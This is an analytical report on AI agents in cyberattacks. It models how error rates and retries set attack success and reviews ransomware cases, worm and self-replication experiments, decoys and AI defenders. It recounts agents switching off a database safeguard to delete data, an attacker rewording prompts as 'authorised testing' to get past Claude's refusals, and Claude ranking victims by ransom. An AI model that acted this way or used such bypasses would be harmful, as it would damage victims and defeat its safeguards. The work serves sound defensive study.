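The agent's skill at repairing errors then made the damage worse. One deletion failed because the database software has a rule against deleting data that another database depends on. The agent worked out the cause, switched the rule off and deleted the database. A less skilled agent might have given up, leaving that data intact.

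### How much of JADEPUFFER was autonomous

Clark gives several reasons to think that an agent, rather than a person or a fixed program, carried out the technical work. The code was full of comments explaining each choice, which people rarely write in code they will use only once. The attacker corrected faults quickly, with fixes that fitted each one. In sessions weeks apart, it also read text that someone had planted on the target and acted on its meaning. The operation ran more than 600 separate pieces of code in a short time.

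None of this shows who planned the attack. Clark acknowledged that he could not see the operator's instructions to the agent and that a human had set up the attack.

The origin of one password is also in dispute. The agent connected to the main database with the administrator's credentials, and some accounts assume that a human supplied them. Sysdig did not see the agent steal them from the victim, and Clark calls their origin "unknown". They could have come from a person, an earlier break-in or a list bought from other criminals.

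Whether someone gave the agent a working administrator password affects what the case shows about errors. Getting one is often among the hardest steps in an attack, and an agent that invents passwords would fail at it. If someone gave this agent the password, it skipped the step where it was most likely to get stuck, and it fixed the failed login and the blocked deletion only after that point.

In September the case still rested on Sysdig's evidence alone, according to Brandefense (2026), a security company.

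### The operator comes back

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published less than three weeks after Clark's first report, describes a new attack through the same entry point. Clark attributes it to the same operator because the ransom note gave the same email address.

This time the agent used a purpose-built ransomware program, which encrypts the file encryption key with a built-in public key. Only someone with the matching private key can decrypt it, so if the operator has kept that private key, a victim who pays can get the files back. The new ransom note tells victims to write for instructions instead of giving a payment address, which a language model could invent.

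Clark cannot tell whether the operator noticed the earlier mistakes or simply acquired better software. Either way, an error that could not be repaired in one attack did not recur in the next, so an estimate of harm based on the first attack would already be out of date. Victims who pay now have a better chance of recovering their files, but the operator also has a better chance of being paid and so more reason to continue.

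The new program also looks for more types of files, about 180, including trained AI models. Clark estimates that rebuilding one of these models for business use costs between $75,000 and $500,000. He saw no sign that the attacker had copied any data, so the encryption was the only means of pressure.

The agent again recovered quickly from a visible failure. It tried to download the ransomware to the target, checked, and found that the file had not arrived. It then wrote six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds, each correcting a fault in the last, until it had another way to get the ransomware onto the machine. The final script included a trial run before the real encryption and a count of the encrypted files afterwards.

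### Fourteen breached companies and no known profit

The attacker in the OALABS case seems to have known little about hacking. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that he used a stolen copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and to a lesser extent OpenAI's Codex. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he often gave only a vague instruction to look into a target. Claude then searched for exposed services and possible flaws, wrote the attack code, tested whether it had got in, and collected the data.

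The attacker breached at least 14 companies. OALABS does not report how many others he tried and failed to breach, so his success rate cannot be calculated. His lack of skill did not stop him, because the agent supplied most of what he lacked.

Refusals hardly slowed the attacker. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude blocked nine requests for breaking its rules and Codex blocked one. He usually got past a block by rewording the request and stressing that he was doing authorised security testing. In the Nx attack, the malware carried a request written in advance, and Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The requests differed in content, so the rates are not strictly comparable. But a person who sees a refusal can try again, so for an attacker it is a recoverable error.

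The attacker probably did not pay for the agent's failed attempts either. In February 2026, he took over a software developer's copy of Claude Code while the developer was still using it. If the developer's account was billed for both users, the attacker lost only time when an attempt failed.

The attack seems to have faltered at making money. For each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report with an estimate of the stolen data's value. In one session it ranked the victims by projected ransom, under the title "Goldmine". The attacker also obtained a list of ways to profit, such as extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. Most of the blocked requests came at this stage, and OALABS found nothing in the logs to confirm that he earned anything.

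Claude's valuations of data are like its claims about important documents, but harder to check. An attacker learns that a password is false as soon as they try it, but the only reliable way to test a dollar estimate is to try to sell the data. An inexperienced attacker cannot tell a sound estimate from an invented one, and may spend weeks trying to sell data that nobody wants.

He may have profited in ways the logs don't show, since he could have sold the data without involving an agent. Counting only successful ransoms would also miss harm to the victims. Even if he earned nothing, 14 companies had an intruder in their systems and presumably had to find out what he had taken, replace their passwords and warn the people affected.

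### Fatal errors and newer models

There is no clear evidence that an agent's own mistake ended any of these attacks. The known mistakes that exposed the attackers were human. The man in the OALABS case put his tools and logs on a server whose owner found them. He also asked Claude to improve a CV that included his full name. The spies in the 2025 campaign used accounts that Anthropic could monitor, and their sustained activity eventually exposed them.

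JADEPUFFER's agent hit a dead end when it tried to forge a login token, because the server did not use the standard secret the forgery required. It got in by another route. The agent on the test network also recovered from failed tasks because it nearly always had other leads to follow. On a network with only one way in, the same mistakes would have stopped the attack, so the agents' apparent resilience is partly due to their targets' weak security.

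It is uncertain how often newer models make the mistakes that Happe and Cito recorded. They used 2024 versions of o1 and GPT-4o. Their replication report of the same title (Happe and Cito, 2026) lists four other set-ups, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but nothing newer than 2025. There seem to be no results for a 2026 model on this network.

The real attacks offer only indirect evidence. The attacker in the OALABS case used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both much newer than GPT-4o. JADEPUFFER's agent, whose model is unknown, repaired its code in seconds or minutes. Both cases suggest that a wrong format or a missing setting now rarely stops an agent for long. But both attacks succeeded at least in part, and nobody has published a count of the commands that failed.

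Newer models can improve most on errors that the computer reports. It does not report a lost key, a backup that may not exist or an invented valuation, all of which come from attacks in 2026. To avoid these errors, an agent has to check steps that appear to have worked. JADEPUFFER's agent did this in the second attack, when its final script counted the encrypted files, but in the first attack there is no sign that it looked for the backup before deleting the databases.

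## How error rates combine into attack success

In the recorded attacks, agents repaired many of their errors, but these records cannot establish how often an agent with a given error rate completes a whole attack chain. Simple arithmetic can give that frequency, as long as its assumptions hold. The simplest case is an attack in which the agent cannot repair any errors.

### Chains and second chances

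Let *n* be the number of steps in the chain and *q* the probability that the agent succeeds at a step on one try. If the agent has one try at each step, and the steps are independent of one another, then:

P(attack succeeds) = *q*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps only 35% of the time. At 50% per step, it completes all ten in about one of every thousand attacks. Many people therefore expect unreliable agents to fail at long attacks, and they are right if the agents cannot retry.

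Now suppose the agent can try each step up to *k* times. It fails the step only if all *k* tries fail, so:

P(step succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With three tries per step, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tries completes a given step 99.9% of the time and a ten-step chain 99% of the time. An agent that succeeds on 50% of tries completes the chain 26% of the time with three tries per step and 99% of the time with ten.

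The chance of success depends heavily on where the agent restarts after a failure. If the 90% agent had to restart the whole attack each time, it would succeed within three attempts only 72% of the time. Retrying only the failed step preserves earlier progress, but the agent has to know which step failed.

### When a failed try can end the attack

On a defended network, some failed tries are fatal errors, which alert the security staff or lock the account the agent was using. Let *d* be the probability that a failed try is fatal. Suppose the agent can try again after any other failure, without limit, and let *s* be the probability that it eventually completes the step.

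The first try succeeds with probability *q*. With probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*), it fails but the attack survives, and the agent is back where it started, with the same chance *s* as before. Therefore:

*s* = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)*s*

Solving for *s* gives:

*s* = *q* / (*q* + *d*(1 − *q*))

The whole chain succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ. The table gives the results for ten steps, with values of *d* chosen for illustration.

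| Success rate per try | 1% of errors fatal | 10% of errors fatal | Every error fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 50% | 91% | 39% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 68% | 3% | 0.00001% |

An agent that is 50% accurate succeeds in 91% of attacks if 1% of its errors are fatal, while a 90% accurate agent succeeds in 35% if all of its errors are fatal. The less accurate agent succeeds more often as long as fewer than about 11% of its errors are fatal.

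The number of failures explains the result. If no error were fatal, the 50% agent would fail once, on average, for every step it completed, or ten times in ten steps. If each failure has a 1% chance of being fatal, the total risk is roughly 10%. The 20% agent would fail four times per completed step, so it would take the same 1% risk 40 times. Halving the number of failures therefore helps the attacker as much as halving the share that are fatal.

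Attackers do not have unlimited time or money. If the agent gives up on a step after *k* tries, its chance of completing the step is:

*s* × [1 − ((1 − *q*)(1 − *d*))ᵏ]

When *k* is 1 this reduces to *q*, and when no error is fatal it becomes the retry formula. For the 50% agent with 1% of errors fatal, three tries per step give a 25% chance of completing ten steps, five tries give 67%, and ten tries give 90%. An agent that gives up early therefore loses most of the benefit of harmless errors.

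### Targets that no number of tries will open

These formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. But if the agent lacks a skill that the step requires, or the target has no weakness to exploit, the next attempt will fail for the same reason as the last.

Suppose an agent can never breach half of all targets, and each try on the other half succeeds 80% of the time. Its average success rate per try is 40%. Three independent tries at 40% would succeed 78% of the time, but this agent breaches just under 50% of targets in three tries and can't exceed 50% with any number of tries. After one failure, there is an 83% chance that the target is one the agent can't breach, and after two failures the chance is 96%, so an attacker who has other targets should try one of those instead.

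An early experiment shows the same pattern. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, gave an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 five tries at each of 15 vulnerabilities on test websites. It succeeded in 42.7% of tries. If all tries had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the agent should have exploited about 94% of the vulnerabilities, or 14 of the 15, at least once. It exploited 11, including two that it exploited on every try, and failed every try on the other four.

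Those four may still have been within the agent's ability, because an agent with a true success rate of 10% fails five times in a row 59% of the time. Starting a new run can also help where continuing the same one does not. Fang and colleagues found that on one vulnerability, GPT-4 never tried the right kind of attack later in a run if it had not started with it, and it succeeded in one of five runs.

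GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models also tend to succeed every time or fail every time at a given task. METR, a research organisation, runs agents many times on tasks that it also times people doing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and call the assumption that runs are independent "certainly wrong". *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs were independent.

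The most detailed evidence on retries in an attack comes from a laboratory worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one around a small open-weight model and released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines, each with at least one planted weakness. The worm gained administrator control in 44% of its attempts, but its average success rate per machine was higher, at 52% for catalogued software flaws and 55% for general weaknesses such as poor configuration. The per-attempt rate was lower because the worm needed only a few tries on easy machines but failed repeatedly on hard ones.

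If each try had an independent 44% chance of success, five tries per machine would compromise 94% of machines. After a week of retrying, the worm controlled an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70%. Some machines may have received fewer than five tries, but a result below 94% is what one would expect if a minority of them were very hard for this model to compromise.

Earlier attempts on this network also affected later ones. In some cases the agent used the right attack on a service that no longer responded properly, probably because a failed attempt had damaged it. When an attempt succeeded, passwords stolen from one machine gave the agent access to others. An attack can therefore become easier or harder as it goes on, which a single success rate per attempt doesn't capture.

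### Unnoticed errors and alternative routes

An agent cannot retry a step that it wrongly believes it has completed. Suppose the earlier agent, which succeeds in half its tries and whose errors are fatal 1% of the time, also overlooks one in ten of its other failures and builds the following steps on them. If it can't go back, an unnoticed error ends the attempt just as a fatal one does. The effective value of *d* then rises from 1% to 10.9%, and the chance of completing ten steps falls from 91% to 36%.

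This is a worst case, because a later step often exposes the mistake, as when a false password doesn't work. The loss is permanent only if nothing reveals the error in time.

Real steps also differ in difficulty. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into a server and install a working copy of their own model on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, agents using the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of runs, found the model files they had to copy in 26%, and produced a working copy in 19%. The largest drop came when the agent handed the copying to a second agent, which found the files only about 40% of the time. Doubling that rate would double the overall success rate, whereas perfecting the break-in would raise it by only about half.

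Multiplying these figures is valid even though the stages depend on one another, because each figure is the success rate among runs that had already passed the previous stage. Multiplying rates that someone measured or guessed separately can give a misleading estimate. For example, if an analyst splits one step with a 90% success rate into three and assigns 90% to each, the estimate drops to 73% although the attack has not changed.

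Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose rules for avoiding such mistakes. They include only steps the attack requires, and leave out any step whose failure is already covered by an earlier one. They also avoid steps whose outcome determines which path the attack takes next. They warn that a chain divided into many steps will still miss some of the routes open to a real attacker. An expert asked only whether a spy agency could get into a network may allow for all of those routes.

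Leaving routes out of the calculation can make a large difference. If an attacker has three independent routes to the same goal, each with the original ten-step chain's 35% chance of success, at least one succeeds 72% of the time. But separate routes often share a cause of failure. If all three depend on one company's model, and the company closes the attacker's account early in 30% of campaigns, the figure falls to 51%, and adding more routes could not raise it above 70%.

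### Ord's constant rate of failure

In the simple chain, each added step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. If the chance of success halves over the first ten steps, it halves again over the next ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents behave this way, with a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person.

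The proposal rests on METR's results for 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, reasoning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and an agent's "50% time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If *T* is that horizon and *t* is the length of a task, a constant rate of failure means:

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

An agent with a horizon of one hour would complete a two-hour task 25% of the time and a four-hour task 6% of the time. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute.

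Ord found that this curve matched METR's data about as well as METR's more complicated one, but he did not run a formal statistical comparison. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then tested, at 59 minutes. With a constant rate, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 19 minutes, but METR's estimate was 15 minutes. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also reports a discrepancy across models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. A constant rate would make them about three times shorter.

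Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The first inference is reasonable, but the second does not follow. An agent that recovers from most of its errors still completes *n* steps with probability *s*ⁿ, so its failure rate per step is also constant and its chance of success also halves at regular intervals. For the 50% agent, success halves with every step if all errors are fatal, and about every 70 steps if 1% of them are.

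Recovering from errors therefore lengthens the half-life, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with task length unless the ability to recover changes during the task. That ability might improve if the agent keeps finding new leads, or decline if unnoticed errors pile up. METR's researchers read samples of failed runs and found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which had repeated the same action. The newer agents still struggled without clear feedback.

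People do better on long tasks than a constant error rate predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. If success halved with every additional hour and a half, it would be 0.4% at 12 hours, though Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%. People may recover better from mistakes, but a mixture of skilled and unskilled people could also explain the result, because the skilled ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

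### Whether the rate of failure falls or rises

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that has one more parameter, called *w* here:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*w*)

The failure rate is constant if *w* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *w* is less than 1. Hamilton found that *w* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. The table compares the two curves for agents with the same 50% horizon.

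| Length of task | Constant rate (*w* = 1) | Falling rate (*w* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% |

The last row matters most to an attacker. An attack ten times longer than the agent's horizon has almost no chance of succeeding under the first curve, but succeeds once in 16 attempts under the second. But the estimates are least certain at such extremes. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

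A falling curve also does not show that agents get more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent completes each step 90% of the time against half of all targets and 50% of the time against the rest. Its average success rate among attacks still under way is 70% at the first step, 76% at the second and 81% at the third. The average rises only because more of the attacks on hard targets have already failed. Ord mentioned this possibility for tasks in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that curves of METR's type cannot rule it out, and that a curve like Hamilton's can occur even when the failure rate rises during each task.

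Repeated runs can distinguish between these explanations. If the rate of failure is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. Zhao therefore compared how often models succeeded twice at a task with how often they succeeded once at longer tasks. If models succeed on two one-hour runs as often as they succeed on a single task shorter than two hours, the rate of failure is rising.

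Zhao found no model for which the data clearly pointed to a falling rate. Zhao also compared pairs of runs that METR had started at different times. In an older release of METR's data, this comparison showed a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In a newer release, it showed a rising rate for three of the five models that allowed the comparison. But when Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people rather than estimated, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed a rising rate.

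The evidence for a rising rate is tentative. It comes from a preprint whose sole author used AI assistants for much of the mathematics. The analysis also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. If long tasks are harder per minute, the same pattern would appear without any build-up of errors. Testing agents on the same task at several lengths would settle the question, but METR's data do not allow that comparison.

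The time a human needs for a task may be a poor unit for counting its steps. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks were for AI and found that difficulty rose steadily with human time, except between two and 30 minutes, where it barely changed. An agent's success on a three-minute task may therefore predict its success on a 30-minute task fairly well, but its success on a five-hour task much less well.

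None of these curves can safely be used to predict the success of long attacks from short tests. METR's tasks also had no opponent and only loose limits on resources, so very few errors would have been fatal in the sense used here. Against an alert defender, a longer attack gives the defender more chances to catch the agent, so success could fall faster than it does on any of these curves.

### Spread from machine to machine

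A worm's success depends less on completing one long chain than on how many copies each copy makes. Let *m* be the number of new targets that each infected machine tries, and *p* the probability that it infects any one of them. The average number of new infections per infected machine is:

*R* = *m* × *p*

The number of infections tends to grow from one generation to the next if *R* is greater than 1, and the outbreak dies out if *R* is less than 1. If each copy of an agent tries ten targets and infects 8% of them, *R* is 0.8, and an outbreak that starts on one machine will reach an average of about five machines in total before it stops. If each copy infects 20% of its targets, *R* is 2, and the tenth generation alone would contain about a thousand machines if targets did not run out. If tries are independent, about 16% of outbreaks at this higher rate would still die out because the first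 few copies happened to fail.

A worm can spread despite a low success rate if each infected machine can try enough targets. At a 1% success rate per target, each machine must try just over 100 targets to infect more than one other machine on average, which is enough for the worm to keep spreading.

Air and colleagues measured how often AI models copied themselves from one machine to the next. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. At those rates, each copy would need at least 6, 12 or 17 targets for the worm to spread. Each server had a different weakness, so the decline does not necessarily mean that copies get worse with each generation. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of runs against the first server and so would need four targets.

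These figures leave out refusals, which were frequent. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first server, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to about 7%. The servers were also easy targets with no defences.

The highest success rate in the experiment, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, is weak evidence about continued spread. Claude's model files are not available to copy, so Claude installed Qwen3.5-122B on the server instead. Qwen would then have carried out the next attack, at its own success rate.

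In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, 88% of the machines that the worm took over ran a new copy of it. If the 44% rate for gaining control refers to all attempts, 39% of attempts produced a new copy. If it refers only to attempts that had identified the weakness, the figure is 32%. The worm would therefore spread if each copy tried three or four uninfected machines on average. But every machine in the experiment was vulnerable and could be reached from every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. If only 5% of machines were vulnerable and nothing else changed, each copy would have to try more than 50 or 60.

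The worm reached an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines in a week. Copies in different places kept retrying the difficult machines, so the number of tries per target grew as the worm spread. A useful estimate of *R* has to come from the early phase, while there are still plenty of targets. Dividing infections by infected machines over the whole week is bound to give a value just under 1, because each new infection has exactly one source and the 20.4 infections came from 21.4 machines (including the attacker's own).

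*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports estimates of *R*, the average number of others each infected agent infects, for attacks that pass between AI agents instead of breaking into machines. For agents infected in the first 15 time steps, *R* was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. It then fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. The estimates come from only three runs per model, with 19 to 30 early infections each, and spreading was very uneven. One agent infected 19 others, which by itself raised its model's average.

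Whether errors build up as an attack spreads depends partly on whether a model has to rewrite the malicious instructions at each hop. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested an attack on agents over as many as five hops. Two of its three methods passed the instructions on as a fixed link or file, which no model had to rewrite, and chains using those two methods averaged more than four hops. Some infected agents failed to carry out the harmful action but still passed the infection on, so this kind of worm can have a higher success rate for spreading than for doing damage.

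A worm's speed is separate from its *R*. Guan's worm took about five days to reach half of its small network because the model had to reason through each target. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that Slammer, a conventional worm, infected most vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. A slow worm with an *R* of 2 will still spread widely if nobody intervenes, but it gives defenders time to stop it.

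A value of *R* measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that repeated contacts, limited capacity and shared causes of failure all shift the threshold, so it must be estimated for each deployment. Shared causes can help or hinder a worm. One successful method works on every machine that runs the same flawed software, but if every copy of the worm runs the same model, one gap in that model's skills can stop them all.

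Defences can also stop an outbreak without blocking every infection. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes current defences for agents as lowering the success rate per hop without bringing it to zero. At an *R* of 2.1, the highest early value in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, preventing slightly more than half of the infections would bring *R* below 1.

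## How defenders make an agent's errors costly

An agent that enters a wrong password loses about a second if the server accepts unlimited guesses. If the server locks the account after five failures and alerts the security staff, the same mistake can end the attack. The defender therefore largely decides what share of an agent's errors are fatal. In the earlier ten-step example, raising that share from 1% to 10% cut the success rate from 91% to 39% for an agent that is right half the time.

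| Defence | Agent error it exploits | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Login limits and lockouts | Wrong password guesses | Stops guessing, but not the use of a working password |
| Alerts on failed or unusual actions | Repeated failures, conspicuous behaviour | Stops the attack if someone responds in time |
| Separated networks | Overlooking the route to the next network | Usually limits the loss to one part of the network |
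| Short-lived credentials | Using a stolen password too late | Stops entry with that password |
| Decoy files and accounts | Mistaking a fake for something valuable | Stops the attack if the alarm leads to a quick cut-off |
| Tested backups | Destroying data or losing the key | Limits the loss only |

### Passwords, networks and backups

Limits on login attempts don't stop an agent that already has the right password. A commentary in SC Media describes a May 2026 security test in which Google's Gemini broke into three real companies. In one case, it guessed passwords until one worked, which a limit on attempts might have prevented. In the other two, it found working credentials in public code repositories.

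Credentials that expire quickly would have helped in those two cases, but many never expire. GitGuardian found that 64% of the leaked secrets confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to SC Media. Their lifetimes also have to be very short. Google reported that one group of attackers took under six hours to build and run an agent-assisted campaign to collect credentials, so a password that changes every month would leave them weeks to use it.

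If defenders separate their networks, an agent that overlooks a lead may never reach the targets on one of them. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack a simulated company with 30 machines and no active defender. The agent captured 20 of 30 flags, which are markers that prove an attacker has reached a target. It never found the connection to the separate database network, which held the other ten.

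Backups are the main protection against aggravating errors. If JADEPUFFER's victim had a recent copy that the agent could not reach, the lost encryption key would have mattered much less. A company also needs to practise restoring its backups, or it may discover only after an attack that they are incomplete. Raz and colleagues matched their prototype's three attacks to different machines, pairing encryption with company servers, destruction with industrial controllers and theft with personal computers. Backups help with the first two, though a factory may still stand idle while its staff restore the controller.

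### How many decoys it takes

Suppose a defender plants three decoy files that look as sensitive as the real ones. The agent is then as likely to take at least one decoy as it is to find at least one of three critical files. At the 69% recall of the larger model in the New York experiment, that chance is 97% if the agent's choices are independent, compared with 69% for a single decoy. An agent with lower recall is less likely to be caught. On the same assumption, three decoys catch an agent with 48% recall 86% of the time and an agent with 90% recall 99.9% of the time. An agent can lower its risk by taking fewer files, but it will then find fewer real ones.

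Correlated misses lower the 97%, at worst to the 69% of a single decoy, so defenders should plant decoys of different kinds.

A decoy stops an attack only if opening it raises an alarm and a person or program cuts the agent off before the damage is done. If there are ten real files and three decoys, and the agent opens the files it has picked in random order, it will open on average about 2.5 real files before its first decoy, compared with 6.9 if there were no decoys. Even an instant cut-off may therefore come too late against an extortionist who needs only one document. A slow response might not protect any files, since the whole attack took under three minutes in the later file-share test by much the same group.

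The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent, Rouxii, that identified open-source honeypots (decoy systems) in 97% of cases when its instructions listed clues to look for, and in 19% without those clues. If an agent with 69% recall could recognise 97% of decoy files, three decoys would catch it only 6% of the time. But some decoys are harder to recognise. *Honeyval* (2026) found that decoy websites run by language models fooled most attacking agents, even though the agents had instructions to watch for decoys and leave if they found one. Most of these websites also cost less to run than the attacks on them.

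### Tests of decoys against agents

An agent that already has a way in may never look at a decoy. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock records service with a page that leaked a real access key. In two exploratory sessions with decoys elsewhere on the service, a small model read the leaked key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy.

Ghifiardi then tested a fake key in place of the real one, running 60 sessions with another small model. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak, but in none of the 20 where the page was closed and none of the 20 with the fake key. Closing the leak was therefore enough to prevent the theft, but the fake key also identified the attacker and cut it off in 19 of its 20 sessions. Cutting off the attacker would matter more on a network with other weaknesses, where an agent that finds one page closed can try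 another way in.

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib et al., 2025) tested decoys on emulated company networks. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten attempts without decoys and in none of the ten attempts against each of three decoy strategies. For any one strategy, that difference could easily be due to chance. The decoys more clearly wasted the agent's effort, since about 90% of its commands went to them.

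In the same experiments, decoys worked better when defenders could detect that an attacker had touched one. On a network modelled on the one in the 2017 Equifax breach, a conventional scripted attacker achieved 86% of its goals despite ten decoy machines and 50 decoy passwords. When Singer and colleagues added detailed monitoring of activity on each machine, the figure fell to 3%. On a network modelled on Colonial Pipeline's, the same change had a smaller effect, reducing the figure from 100% to 60%.

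In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used decoys to divert attackers without blocking them. Before an attack, a language model reads a web application's source code, plans fake pages and passwords, and lists the real pages most at risk. If a monitoring program then detects a visitor using a decoy or attacking a listed page, it sends all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the site.

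The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions.

| Attacker and tasks | Real site compromised, no defence | Real site compromised, with diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX remained nearly as good at attacking. Its attacks still worked on 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, but always on the copy. The attacker gets no error message when this happens, and agents in real attacks were worst at repairing errors of this kind. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs with decoys, a total that includes runs with an extended version of the defence.

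These results are more informative about diversion than about decoys. In 17 of the 31 valid runs on the first set of tasks, ARTEX revealed itself by attacking a listed page. Roh and colleagues did not test whether blocking the attacker at that point would have worked as well. Their program could always identify the attacker's requests, but on the internet an attacker who changes address may look like a new visitor.

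### AI agents as defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also had AI agents run the defence. In one-hour tests, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks while defending agents tightened settings and blocked connections. The defenders used either the same model or a smaller one.

| Defended machines | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
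| One | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| All | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine did little because the attacker could use another with the same weakness. Defending all of them stopped the attack, but on the larger network the defenders did this by making every server unreachable. At a real company, this would have protected the data but shut down services, perhaps for longer than the attacker could have.

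Two larger exercises ran for hours and gave the defender full knowledge of the network and a 30-minute head start. In the first, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 lengthened the attack from about four hours to 12 and reduced the number of machines lost from 11 to six, but the attacker still won. The defender had changed the staff passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, and the attacker read the new staff passwords in that system's logs.

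In the second exercise, the defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker took no machines in almost seven hours. Without a defender, it had taken 16 machines in about 48 hours over five sessions, but only three of them in the first session, which lasted about four hours. Comparing 16 machines with none therefore overstates the defender's effect.

Defending agents make serious errors too. When the smaller model defended the first network, it locked itself out of its own machine by switching off password logins without setting up another way in. The attacker took over 11 machines, as many as it did with no defender. On the second network, the same model put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, but the attacker made no progress in almost five hours, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and login limits.

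These were single runs of each set-up, and most of the researchers work for a security company or the firm that supplied the exercises.

### False alarms

Alerts help only if the security staff can pick out the real ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small organisation whose computers log a million events a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so the base rate *b* is 20 in a million. If the detector flags a share *r* of the intrusion records and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then:

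P(alarm is real) = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Even if the detector misses nothing, flagging one in 1,000 harmless events produces about 1,000 false alarms a day alongside 20 real ones, so only 2% of alarms are real. If it flags one in 100,000, about two thirds are real. Improving the detection rate barely helps because it doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to alarms long before the share of real ones fell to 2%.

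An error-prone agent makes the defender's job easier because every failed action adds another suspicious record. In the first of the two long exercises, the defender counted 6,192 attempts to guess passwords. If the attack in Axelsson's example left that many records, about 86% of the alarms would be real at the same false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. If the agent made few mistakes, the share of real alarms would be closer to the original 2%.

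Companies now use language models to sort alerts, and these models also make mistakes. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a simulated attack, to GPT-4.1 and let it search the surrounding records. With each of five common ways of organising its reasoning, the model dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. It often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. With one method, it dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30% when they found something.

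In a redesigned system, one agent challenges another's conclusion and a third decides. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts. These figures may be optimistic, because Tsegai and colleagues designed the system after studying errors on the same alerts. Attacks also made up 18% of their sample, far more than in ordinary work. Their results imply that the system passed on about 1.2% of harmless alerts. At these rates, if only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, about 8% of the alerts reaching analysts would be real attacks. Analysts would still have far fewer alerts to read, about 1,270 out of every 100,000.

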